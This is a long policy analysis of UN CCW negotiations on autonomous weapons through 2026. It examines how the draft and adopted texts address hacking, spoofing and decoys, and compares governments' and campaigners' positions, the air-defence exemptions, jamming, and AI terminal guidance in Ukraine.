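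In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, which bring their own lawyers and engineers. It agreed on guiding principles in 2019, conclusions in 2023 and, in 2026, a longer "set of elements" for a possible agreement.

### Hacking and spoofing in the 2019 principles

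The group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, and the CCW's members endorsed them that November. American officials helped draft them and have cited them ever since, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law centre at the US military academy.

One principle deals with hostile interference. It lists four matters that "should be considered" when a state develops or acquires a new weapon of this kind:

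- physical security;
- "appropriate non-physical safeguards (including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing)";
- the risk that terrorist groups acquire the weapon;
- the risk of proliferation, meaning its spread to others.

A government can consider a safeguard, reject it and still comply with "should be considered". Suppose a procurement team learns that a drone accepts false satellite signals. If the team prices an antenna that would reject them, decides that it costs too much and buys the drone anyway, it has still considered the safeguard. The principle on legal reviews is firmer, since a state "must" determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The sentence on safeguards also covers only development and acquisition, so it does not require anyone to reassess the weapon if an enemy finds a new way to deceive it after the purchase.

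The other three items on the list are about keeping the weapon out of the wrong hands. Hacking belongs with them, because a hacker who takes over a drone has in effect stolen it. Spoofing is different, because a drone that follows a false signal still belongs to the side that launched it and may attack the wrong vehicle on that side's behalf. The principle does not define "data spoofing," which surely includes false navigation signals but probably not a truck painted to deceive the drone.

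The principles give other reasons for keeping people involved. States must retain human responsibility because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and interaction between people and machines should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with international law. The principle on this interaction lists "the operational context" as a factor in how much interaction is needed. A government could argue that an enemy with good decoys is part of that context and calls for closer supervision, but the group did not make that argument. It agreed on the sentence about hacking in 2018, in a list of ten principles, and added the principle on human-machine interaction a year later.

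### From the 2023 report to the rolling text

By 2023 the group was paying more attention to limits on use. Its report that year called for states, when necessary, to restrict a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and to train its operators. Such limits contain the damage from a deception even if nobody foresaw it, and they do not require the weapon to resist the deception.

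The CCW's members then asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant drafting the contents of a possible agreement without promising that it would be binding. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. He compiled a "rolling text" from states' proposals and revised it as they commented. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024 and May 2025, with partial revisions in between and afterwards.

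The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's five-section *Rolling text* (2025) does not mention hacking, spoofing, cybersecurity or robustness. It mentions countermeasures once, in a provision that would let states retain autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law only for training and "the development of countermeasures", and only in the smallest number necessary.

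The subject was therefore missing more than eight months before the late changes that angered several delegations. The chair, who assembled the text from proposals, may have left it out because nobody insisted on it, so its absence does not show that a government demanded its removal. Any delegation could still try to revive the 2019 principle. The omission does not repeal that principle, since the group's mandate was to build on its earlier recommendations and conclusions.

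Several clauses in the December text still bear on deception:

- States should prevent and mitigate "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". Poisoned data fit this awkwardly, because the developer did not intend the bias but the enemy did.
- States should ensure that "the system" cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during a mission. An enemy who alters the parameters through a hacked data link is not the system, so the clause seems to miss the more dangerous case.
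- States should mitigate automation bias, which contributed to the first Patriot accident of 2003.
- To reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", states should provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training.

All the remedies in the last clause apply to the people who use the weapon, not to its sensors or software. The group comes close here to treating people as the safeguard against a wrong attack, whatever its cause.

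### Whether a rule about effects covers deception

The strongest provision for this purpose prohibits states from using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", "as required by IHL [international humanitarian law] in the circumstances of their use". Because the rule covers effects regardless of their cause, it applies even to tricks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a list of forbidden vulnerabilities would go out of date as soon as an enemy invented a new trick.

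Its reach depends on what the deception does.

| Deception | Does the rule on effects apply? |
|---|---|
| Stripes that hide a military truck | Hardly, because a weapon that does not fire has no effects in attack |
| A dummy tank in an empty desert | Yes, but the user can foresee that the worst result is a wasted munition |
| False navigation signals that move a drone out of its permitted area | Yes, and a boundary that exists only in software may not limit the effects |
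| A pattern that makes buses resemble military trucks | Yes, if the user cannot foresee or contain the resulting attacks |
| Poisoned training data | Yes in principle, though the user may have no means of finding out |
| A hacker who lands the drone and keeps it | No, because no attack takes place |

Unlike the 2019 principle, the rule separates deceptions that endanger civilians from those that only waste a weapon. It also focuses on attacks on the wrong object, the error that matters most to the case for human control.

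The word "anticipated" causes difficulty. Suppose a commander launches 50 drones, each with one munition and a 1 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. If the errors are independent, the commander can expect an average of one wrong attack every two operations, and more than three in a single operation only about once in 600 operations. But the drones run the same software. If an enemy finds a pattern that makes it misidentify civilian vehicles, and enough vehicles carry that pattern, all 50 drones could attack the wrong targets in one operation.

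On a lenient reading, a commander who knows the average has anticipated the effects. On a stricter reading, the commander has to anticipate what a competent enemy could cause, so the only dependable figure is the number of munitions. Fifty wrong attacks might be tolerable over empty sea, where each would hit a floating decoy, but not over a town.

The phrase "in the circumstances of their use" supports the strict reading, because enemy decoys are plainly a circumstance of war, but "as required by IHL" supports the lenient one, because that law judges commanders by what they could reasonably have known. The most likely result lies in between. An army that operates where others have reported false navigation signals has to allow for them, but a trick that nobody has seen before would not make its attack unlawful. The rule therefore covers deception that the user ought to have foreseen, even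 though it does not mention deception.

The December text recommends testing, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", so that people understand a weapon's limits "in their expected use". A state that simulates only weather and traffic will discover fewer weaknesses than one that includes a hostile team, and will therefore have to anticipate fewer. This creates a perverse incentive not to look for weaknesses, which UNIDIR's researchers also identified in legal reviews. Naming deception in the testing clause would reduce this incentive, because a state could no longer call a simulation realistic if it had left the enemy out.

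The rule is also meant to work with limits on use. Users should be able to anticipate and control the effects by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". For the 50 drones, a limit of one engagement each changes nothing, because each carries only one munition. A limit of ten engagements for the whole operation would cut the worst case by four fifths. The wording allows either kind of limit, so a state worried about deception should limit the total number of engagements in the operation.

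### What the drafts gained and lost in 2026

For a while in 2026, the draft came closer to setting a standard for robustness. A draft report of 7 July called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments", according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would also have required states to ensure that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were "adequately predictable and reliable", and it called for traceability and explainability. The December text does not mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability.

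"Adequately" is no more exact than "sufficient" or "appropriate" in the US directive. But a tester can measure how reliably a drone identifies trucks by showing it trucks and buses, with and without disguises, and counting the errors. Measuring whether a commander can anticipate the effects of a whole operation is much harder. A requirement for reliable identification would have been a natural place for technical experts to address deception later.

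On 3 September, the Thursday of the final week, In den Bosch circulated a revision. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, records that he had removed a paragraph because some delegations objected to the word "shall", which sounds like treaty language. He said he could have changed it to "should", but thought that this might weaken duties that states already have. Austria's delegate described the removed paragraph as dealing with manufacturing and other issues, which matches the December clause on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. If that clause was the one removed, the only mention of countermeasures was removed with it.

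In den Bosch also made a small change to the paragraph on understanding the weapon. States would no longer have to ensure that people understood its use and effects, only that these could be understood. He considered actual understanding difficult to ensure. The change matters considerably when a commander's drone is vulnerable to spoofing, because a technical manual that describes the weakness may satisfy the new wording even if the commander has not read it.

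Some delegations said the technical terms in that paragraph had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. He kept the terms and added explanations of them. Switzerland called the revision a "possible landing zone" and warned that further deletions would put the whole package at risk. Brazil called wholesale deletion or further weakening untenable.

The group adopted the deletions anyway. On Friday evening the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for running past a deadline, and delegates reconvened at 7.30 to finish. The group's report is dated 4 September, although the talks ended early on the 5th. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also omits design and development, as well as ethical considerations, and narrows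 the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law.

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported more generally that the United States had sought flexibility, including on human judgment, and that both governments preferred national guidelines to binding international rules. A week later Austria, without naming any government, complained to a preparatory committee that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Hacking and spoofing are not on Human Rights Watch's list of what was lost in the talks, which is consistent with their being dropped before the final week.

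The loss of the phrase "design and development" may matter as much for protection against deception as the loss of "reliability". Data poisoning happens during development, so a text that covers only use gives less support to a duty to check where training data came from.

### What the group adopted

The group's final report, which has the UN symbol CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, does not bind anyone. In den Bosch summarised it for the preparatory committee, as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records in another automatic transcript. The surviving elements are:

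- a working definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems;
- the application of international humanitarian law, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement for control and human judgment, with measures for exercising them;
- measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, on the basis that its use and anticipated effects "can be understood";
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

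The prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit is probably still in the final text as well. It was paragraph 32 in July. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate still listed a paragraph 32 among the provisions with the word "must" a few hours before adoption. Human Rights Watch confirms that the final text restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

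Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" only reflects duties each state already has, and that control and human judgment set no new legal standard. If other governments take the same view, the rule on effects adds no new duties for any state. It would still have some value as a shared description of existing law, which a military lawyer could cite when objecting to an attack.

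The wording of the requirement for human involvement has also changed. The December text asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but in the transcripts both the chair and Türkiye's delegate refer to "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" need not describe the control, so a government might argue that an automatic cut-off counts as control. Human Rights Watch reads the final text as affirming human control, and most delegations probably meant that. But a cut-off that relies on the weapon's own position signal is useless once an enemy has falsified the signal, so the ambiguity matters more for deception than for ordinary faults.

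The argument over this wording had gone on for months. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that at the March session the US delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The American phrase describes the person's conduct. A commander deceived by an enemy has usually acted in good faith, and often with care, and so could meet this standard while the weapon attacked the wrong people.

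The definition also leaves a possible gap. Before adoption, In den Bosch explained that it depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers' purpose. It covers a weapon that searches for any member of a class, such as enemy tanks. But his explanation implies that it may not cover a weapon if the people planning the attack have themselves identified the particular group of targets, such as one formation of vehicles. An enemy could still deceive such a weapon by moving the formation and leaving dummies or civilian vehicles in its place. The new elements might not apply to that attack, although the general law of war would.

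### How far the texts answer the five questions

| Question | The 2019 principle on safeguards | The rolling text of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which interference? | Hacking and data spoofing | None named |
| Which measure? | None | Whether users can anticipate and limit the effects |
| What level? | None | Whatever humanitarian law requires in the circumstances |
| Which test? | None | Testing that includes realistic simulations, with no number of trials |
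| Who checks, and what follows a failure? | Each state, with no stated consequence | Each state, which may not use a weapon that fails |

In the December text, the group removed the only named threats and added a prohibition. This is probably better for civilians, because a state could satisfy the old principle by holding a meeting, whereas a commander can violate the prohibition. But the state that wants to use the weapon decides whether the weapon has failed, and sharing experience with legal reviews is voluntary. The text also requires effective "internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. An investigation could reveal that an enemy had deceived a weapon, but only after the attack, and the state would not have to disclose the finding.

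Between December and September the group, as far as the public accounts show, left it to states to name threats, and it removed the reference to reliability, which might have supplied a better measure. The removal would be easier to defend if the text had replaced reliability with another technical quality. Governments fairly objected that the four terms have no settled meaning in humanitarian law, but they could have answered this objection by defining the terms, as the chair tried to do on the Thursday.

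### Two more years

The UN General Assembly has pressed the Geneva process to move faster. It adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 (78/241), 2024 (79/62) and 2025 (80/57). In the 2025 resolution, it reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also warned of proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", a concern also found in the 2019 principle. Its resolutions do not bind states, and it cannot instruct the CCW.

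Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, notes that the 2025 resolution called on the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". It had the support of 156 states. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee that called outright for negotiations. By September, 70 of the CCW's 128 members favoured negotiating a binding instrument, according to a Stop Killer Robots figure cited by Human Rights Watch, but a majority cannot overrule the other members.

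At the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, members settled for agreeing to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reports that a group of governmental experts has two years to do this and will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open".

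Making the rules legally binding would not by itself make them testable. If the members turned the December text into a treaty unchanged, a government could still decide for itself that it had anticipated the effects of its drones well enough. A non-binding annex with a clear test could still be useful to armies that wanted to follow it. The new group therefore has to settle the rules' legal status and, separately, make them testable. Most of the public argument in November concerned only the legal status.

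CCW states have agreed on numerical limits before. The amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996, has a technical annex that covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a back-up mechanism that deactivates the mine, no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. At 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer could support the first limit by testing 29 mines with no failures, and the second by testing 2,995 with no failures. The annex does not specify a sample size or appoint an outside checker, but it does set limits against which mines can be tested.

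An annex for autonomous weapons would be harder to write than one for mines. A mine's timer fails because of cold, damp or poor manufacture, and publishing the test does not change these causes. But an opponent would read the annex on autonomous weapons and look for a deception it had left out, so the experts would have to specify a mock attacker as well as a maximum rate of wrong engagements.

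## Governments and campaigns that cite hacking and spoofing

A text that needs every government's consent reveals little about each government's views. In 2024 governments submitted their own views on autonomous weapons, after the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect them. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) prints the replies after a summary. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and 33 from other bodies. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) notes that the 58 include joint texts from groups such as the European Union and the Caribbean Community. The campaign found that 47 of the 58 submissions supported some form of prohibition or regulation, as the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reports.

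Hacking is a minor theme in the summary. One of its 93 paragraphs lists technological risks that several states raised: "malicious cyberactivity", faults in hardware and software, and decisions based on incorrect or misinterpreted information. The last item would cover spoofing, which the summary does not name.

### Six governments and their conclusions

Four of the governments in the table name hacking or a similar weakness. Luxembourg and Japan describe a loss of control without mentioning hackers.

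| Government | The risk in its own words | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | "vulnerable to hacking" | A ban on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control |
| Honduras | "highly vulnerable to hackers" | Regulation that keeps full human control |
| Pakistan | "may also be vulnerable to cyberattacks" | A ban on some weapons and strict limits on the rest |
| Austria | "artificial intelligence-specific vulnerabilities" | Technical safeguards, in addition to a ban and limits |
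| Luxembourg | A weapon that acts "contrary to the will of the operator or commander" | An off switch, in addition to a ban and limits |
| Japan | "the inability of a system to operate as intended by its users" | Human involvement and limits on use, under rules that need not be binding |

Costa Rica comes closest to using hacking as a reason for a ban, but it raises the subject in a passage about crime. It fears that vulnerable weapons will encourage more cybercrime groups, which could change a weapon's functions and targets. Its main argument for a ban is that machines have limited ability to judge a situation as people would. Costa Rica also says hacking makes a weapon "less predictable", and it wants to ban weapons with functions that nobody can predict. Hacking could therefore support the ban, but the same reasoning would apply to weapons that Costa Rica does not propose to ban, because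 a hacker can make any computer-controlled weapon do something its owner did not expect.

Honduras cites hackers and mechanical failures, then concludes that "human control must always prevail". The reason it gives in that sentence is human rights, although the overall argument resembles Scharre's. Honduras also warns that hackers could damage the systems through which people control autonomous weapons. If so, the attack that makes an operator need a stop button may also disable it. Honduras, which says it has basic autonomous weapons, is responding with cybersecurity measures and training.

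Pakistan mentions cyberattacks in only one sentence, at the end of a paragraph on arms races, but its proposed limits would do a lot to contain a hacked or deceived weapon. The weapon could attack only objects that are military by nature, away from concentrations of civilians, and only in a limited number of engagements that a person could interrupt. Pakistan also wants a technical annex like the one in the protocol on mines, but with best practices on testing and reviews instead of numerical limits.

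Austria treats vulnerability to deception as a safety problem to be fixed in the weapons it would permit. It asks governments to ensure cybersecurity and the "integrity, quality and veracity of data". The data requirement covers poisoned training data and false sensor signals, which a rule about hacking can miss. Austria would ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately explain, predict or control, which might include weapons that remain easy to fool.

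Luxembourg's off switch works only if a commander notices the problem in time and can still reach the weapon. If a drone mistakes a bus for a military truck, the commander may learn of it only after the strike. Japan acknowledges that a weapon without human involvement may harm civilians unexpectedly, and says it does not intend to develop lethal ones. But it wants "effective rules" from the Geneva talks rather than legally binding provisions.

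None of the six argues for a ban on the basis of hacking alone. The four that name technical weaknesses cite no incident or experiment to show how likely an attack is. Ireland gives more evidence on bias, which readers can check, unlike a bare statement that weapons are vulnerable. Its submission in the United Nations report cites a review of 133 biased AI systems from many parts of the economy, of which 59 showed gender bias and 34 showed both gender and racial bias. The review covered only systems already known to be biased, so it can't show how common bias is, and it provides little evidence about weapons.

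### The exemption for air defence

Several governments would leave automatic air and missile defences out of any new rules. They argue that these systems are defensive and that their algorithms are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Germany says the Patriot, for example, "can and must" be able to operate without human intervention once activated, and that this raises no problem under humanitarian law or ethics.

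The two Patriot accidents of 2003 make that hard to accept. In the second, the operators responded to a false missile track, and determinism does not protect against false tracks. It may even help an enemy, who can find a signal that produces the wrong output and expect it to work again. The distinction also does not separate air defences from AI, because once developers freeze a classifier, it normally gives the same picture the same label every time, even though it expresses the result as a probability.

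The Philippines, which wants a treaty, supports a similar exemption because interceptors respond only to hostile aircraft and projectiles that are already approaching. This assumes that the system has identified them correctly, which spoofing can prevent. A better reason for the exemption is that a missile attack leaves little time to respond, but that justifies accepting the risk of deception without reducing it.

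### Governments that see no need for new rules

Russia told the Secretary-General that there were "no convincing grounds" for new limits on autonomous weapons. It holds that existing humanitarian law applies fully and that states should implement it faithfully. Israel also considers existing law sufficient. It says international law does not require human control as such, although control may help a state meet its other obligations.

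This position, like Schmitt's, treats vulnerability to hacking as a reason to choose carefully where to use a weapon. It has the advantage of applying to every weapon, but it works only if the commander knows about the vulnerability. Israel objects to turning predictability and reliability into rules of humanitarian law, and without such a rule, fewer people have a duty to look for vulnerabilities.

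Russia accepts that people should have control, but it defines control broadly. Either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" may intervene, so one machine could supervise another. Russia's list of ways to exercise control begins with making weapons more reliable and more tolerant of faults. Fault tolerance usually helps when a component breaks, but a receiver can accept a false signal while working perfectly. If the upper-level system relies on the same signal, nothing will prompt it to intervene.

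The United States makes a similar argument based on existing law. Its *Law of War Manual* finds no specific prohibition on autonomy, and its delegation in Geneva rejected the phrase "human control" in March 2026. In 2024, the Arms Control Association listed the United States, China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom among the major states that opposed a treaty or were undecided. China, however, told the Secretary-General that states should consider a legal ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

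These governments also expect benefits from autonomy. India says that new technologies could improve compliance with humanitarian law. Russia says that automation gives existing systems an "adequate degree of specificity and accuracy". According to the summary in the United Nations report, machines could also avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state, or by the operator's "moral, religious and ethical predisposition". This last benefit is a strange one to claim, because the moral disposition that may cause an error may also lead an operator to refuse an unlawful order.

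The claim about civilian harm can be true in ordinary conditions and false against a capable enemy. Suppose an autonomous drone hits a civilian object in 1 of 100 attacks, while a remotely piloted one does so in 3. When the enemy deceives them, the figures rise to 30 and 5. If *q* is the share of attacks in which the enemy manages this, the two drones do equal harm when:

1 × (1 − *q*) + 30*q* = 3 × (1 − *q*) + 5*q*, so *q* = 2/27 ≈ 0.074

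The autonomous drone becomes more dangerous than the alternative once the enemy succeeds in more than about 7 per cent of attacks. The numbers are invented, but any government that claims a humanitarian benefit needs real ones. Of these, tests without a hostile team supply only the 1 and the 3.

### Why not ban remotely piloted drones?

If vulnerability to hacking were enough to justify banning a weapon, there would be a clear case for banning remotely piloted drones. A pilot flies them over a radio or satellite link, and a hacker who takes over the link may be able to steer the aircraft or fire its weapons. An autonomous weapon can in principle fly without any link after launch, which gives hackers one fewer way to take control of it.

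Few governments propose to treat fully autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike. Cuba would ban fully autonomous weapons but only regulate semi-autonomous ones, which it says include drones. It wants stricter rules as autonomy and lethality increase. The strictest rules would not necessarily apply to the weapons most vulnerable to hacking, since a drone with a poorly protected communications link may be easier to take over than an autonomous weapon with no link.

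The best reply is that autonomy changes what happens after the enemy succeeds. Someone who hijacks a piloted drone still has to fly it and choose its targets, but a false signal or misleading pattern can redirect a whole fleet of autonomous drones with no further work by the enemy, and those drones can keep attacking at machine speed. A pilot watching a screen may see that the aircraft has turned the wrong way or that the supposed truck is a bus, and can warn the other pilots even if that aircraft is already lost.

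Suppose 40 drones each carry four munitions and can make one attack every 10 minutes. The enemy has found a pattern that makes the software label buses as military trucks, and enough buses carry it to keep every drone supplied with targets. In the piloted fleet, pilots rely on the software's labels but can also see the video.

| What happens | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|
| The fleet is autonomous, and nobody notices for an hour | 160 |
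| The fleet is autonomous, but each drone carries only one munition | 40 |
| Half of the pilots in a piloted fleet notice at once and warn the rest before the second attack | 20 |
| A hacker takes over one piloted drone and uses all its munitions | 4 |
| A hacker finds a flaw that gives access to every link in the piloted fleet | 160 |

The reply rests mainly on the comparison between the first and third rows, which is persuasive where the pilots have their own view of the target. If they see only the software's labels, half of them will not notice, and most of the advantage disappears. The last row shows that large-scale failures are not unique to autonomous weapons. Piloted drones can share encryption software, satellites and a control station, so one flaw may expose all of them. Their pilots would know at once that something was wrong, but they would have no working controls to stop it.

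The reply is therefore stronger against deception than against hacking, and it supports limits at least as well as a ban. Giving each drone one munition cuts the worst case from 160 wrong attacks to 40 without putting a person in control of each strike. An inspector can also see how many munitions a drone carries, whereas a software update may make a piloted drone autonomous without any visible change. To justify a ban on the grounds of hacking, a government would have to show that limits, supervision and better security together still leave too much risk. It would then have to explain why the same standard does not also rule out a piloted fleet that depends on one vulnerable link.

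### What the campaigns emphasise

Campaigners rarely make hacking their main argument. In a 2024 news release, Human Rights Watch objected to "delegating life-and-death decisions to machines" and to the absence of meaningful human control. On 12 November 2026, shortly before the review conference in Geneva, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots issued a joint statement warning of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability (Human Rights Watch, 2026). An attack caused by a decoy could be indiscriminate, but the organisations do not mention decoys, hacking or spoofing.

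Stop Killer Robots' August 2026 briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, does not mention hacking or spoofing either. The campaign says that 130 countries support a legally binding instrument, and it asks governments to add a ban on weapons that target people. It cites press reports that armies have deployed autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza. These reports support the case for urgency, but they do not show how often an enemy has taken over or deceived such a weapon.

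Bias and dignity receive far more attention than hacking and spoofing. In a submission on military AI, Stop Killer Robots argued that AI systems inevitably reproduce the biases of society. It also warned of "digital dehumanisation", in which a system reduces people to data and uses the data to decide or act against them. As an example of bias, Ireland told the Secretary-General that a system may classify civilian men as combatants because men have traditionally fought in wars.

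This emphasis is sensible if the aim is a lasting ban. Developers can respond to concerns about hacking with better encryption and to concerns about spoofing with another sensor, but they cannot use a software update to resolve the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person. If the campaigns argued from hacking, they would also be drawn into a dispute about piloted drones and other networked weapons, which the treaty they seek would not cover.

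The campaigns' argument about bias is less secure, because it has the same weakness as an argument about hacking. Stop Killer Robots accepts that developers can reduce bias but says they cannot eliminate it. Nobody can eliminate vulnerability to deception either, and human soldiers are also biased and fall for tricks. The case for a ban must therefore also explain why the remaining errors are unacceptable. For weapons that target people, the campaigns find that reason in dignity, so they would have much less reason to object to a biased system that attacks only empty radar stations.

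Campaigners still have good reason to say more about deception. A ban on targeting people would leave weapons aimed at vehicles and buildings in use, and such a weapon could kill the passengers of a bus mistaken for a truck. Governments unmoved by arguments about dignity may also listen to a warning that the enemy could turn their own drones against their troops.

### Whether a robust weapon would be acceptable

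Making autonomous weapons impossible to hack or deceive would answer only some of the objections to them, because others are moral. The Philippines bases its demand for meaningful human control on the inviolability of human dignity, which it says goes beyond legal considerations. Egypt argues that an algorithm might be programmed to determine what is legal but "can never be programmed to determine what is ethical". In the conclusions of the United Nations report, the Secretary-General calls machines with the power and discretion to take lives "morally repugnant".

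Robustness to deception would partly answer the objection about accountability. Guatemala points out that a court cannot hold an abstract entity such as an autonomous weapon criminally responsible. If a weapon reliably did what its commander set it to do, the commander could less easily blame the machine or the enemy for an unlawful attack. Robustness would not remove bias, however, because a classifier that ignored every decoy might still consistently mistake civilian men for fighters.

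Governments that would regulate some autonomous weapons rather than ban them all have more reason to welcome one that resists deception. New Zealand does not seek a blanket ban and accepts that autonomous weapons that meet ethical and legal requirements may offer legitimate military benefits. Austria and Pakistan would also permit some weapons under limits. Resistance to deception could decide whether these governments accept a drone that attacks only tanks, in an empty area and with a person able to stop it.

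They would then need evidence that the drone is robust, and Stop Killer Robots doubts that developers can provide it for complex systems. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the Geneva talks in March, the campaign said that "realistic simulations" could indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons would behave. More complex systems "could not reliably be tested in this way". The campaign believes that many of these systems could not be under meaningful human control.

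Woo and Lee's experiment showed that the warning about simulation is well founded. But physical trials against a hostile team can still at least measure how a weapon performs against attackers with known means. Complexity is also a better reason to doubt testing than a lack of determinism. Even if a frozen classifier always gives the same result for the same input, it is hard to test because an enemy can choose from an enormous number of inputs.

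Thirteen governments, among them Costa Rica, the Philippines and the State of Palestine, proposed a draft protocol in 2022 and revised it in 2023, and three more have since joined. Besides rigorous testing, the draft would require limits on the complexity of a weapon's data processing, so that people can understand and predict the system. These limits could be made measurable, for instance by capping the number of inputs or banning certain kinds of model. They would make testing easier but would not necessarily make the weapon harder to fool, since a simple radar-seeking missile is easy to understand and will still fly towards a decoy transmitter.

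The governments that want new rules name hacking, cyberattacks and AI-specific vulnerabilities, but they leave out most of what a testable requirement needs, including a measure of failure under attack and a level that a weapon must reach. Pakistan proposes national mechanisms to oversee and investigate violations, and Austria proposes a regular international review of how states implement the rules. New Zealand notes that legal reviews of new weapons have no common standards and that states need not share the results. Russia considers it "futile" to develop a universal mandatory procedure for these reviews and would accept only a voluntary exchange of good practice.

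## Jamming as an argument against keeping a person in the loop

Honduras and Costa Rica cite the danger of hacking and call for human control, but jamming can be an argument against it. If a drone may attack only after an operator approves the target by radio, an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the radio. A rule requiring live approval therefore makes jammers more valuable to the enemy.

### The argument from a broken link

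The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, reports a belief that autonomous weapons could operate where communications are degraded or denied and traditional systems may fail. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, goes further in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He argues that the war in Ukraine has made AI-enabled weapons a necessity because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. He also argues that US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

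1. An enemy can cut the link between operator and weapon.
2. A weapon that needs live approval cannot attack without the link.
3. Armed forces sometimes have to attack where the enemy is jamming.
4. Therefore some weapons must be able to attack without live approval.

Scharre's argument for human control also starts from enemy interference, but it concerns deception, which can make a weapon attack the wrong object, whereas jamming stops it from attacking at all. The same drone can be vulnerable to both, so neither argument refutes the other.

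This argument rules out requiring live approval for every attack, but it does not follow that a weapon should choose its own targets. A drone can finish an attack that a person ordered before the jamming began.

Speed is a separate reason for autonomy. In the passages NDTV quotes, the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine cites speed rather than jamming. One of Horowitz's examples, the Phalanx, also concerns speed. It is a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. An operator switches it to automatic mode when too many threats are incoming for a person to handle. Unlike the pilot of a jammed drone, that operator would not be helped by a better communications link.

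### Guidance for the last stretch in Ukraine

Many drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers by live video. According to the website Trench Art, Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone team there, found standard models "highly susceptible to electronic-warfare jamming", but AI guidance in the final approach has since largely solved the problem.

With this terminal guidance, the pilot typically flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the video. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* puts this final stretch at 100 to 1,000 metres. At an assumed 100 kilometres per hour, the drone would fly on its own for 4 to 36 seconds.

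CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, gives the best-known success rates. Its author, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the report as saying that a target often requires one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

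These estimates have several weaknesses:

- The report describes the result as a three- to fourfold improvement. That fits a starting rate of about 20 per cent, but from 10 per cent the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.
- The number of drones per target may not be independent evidence. A success rate of 12 per cent implies about eight drones for each success, and a rate of 75 per cent implies between one and two.
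- Precision is "not very high", in the report's words, and Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point.
- Autonomous navigation also makes up for unskilled pilots, so jamming accounts for only part of the difference.

The success rates also omit the share of attacks that hit something the pilot did not intend to hit, which is the most important figure for the case for human control. A strike that lands reasonably close to a truck in an open field has probably succeeded, but one that lands just as close to a truck in a village street may also hit a house.

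Following a target that a person chose is different from choosing a new one. When Bondar's report came out, she told Nover for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not deployed in Ukraine, at least not yet. Stop Killer Robots has since cited press reports that armies have used autonomous weapons there, so her statement may be out of date.

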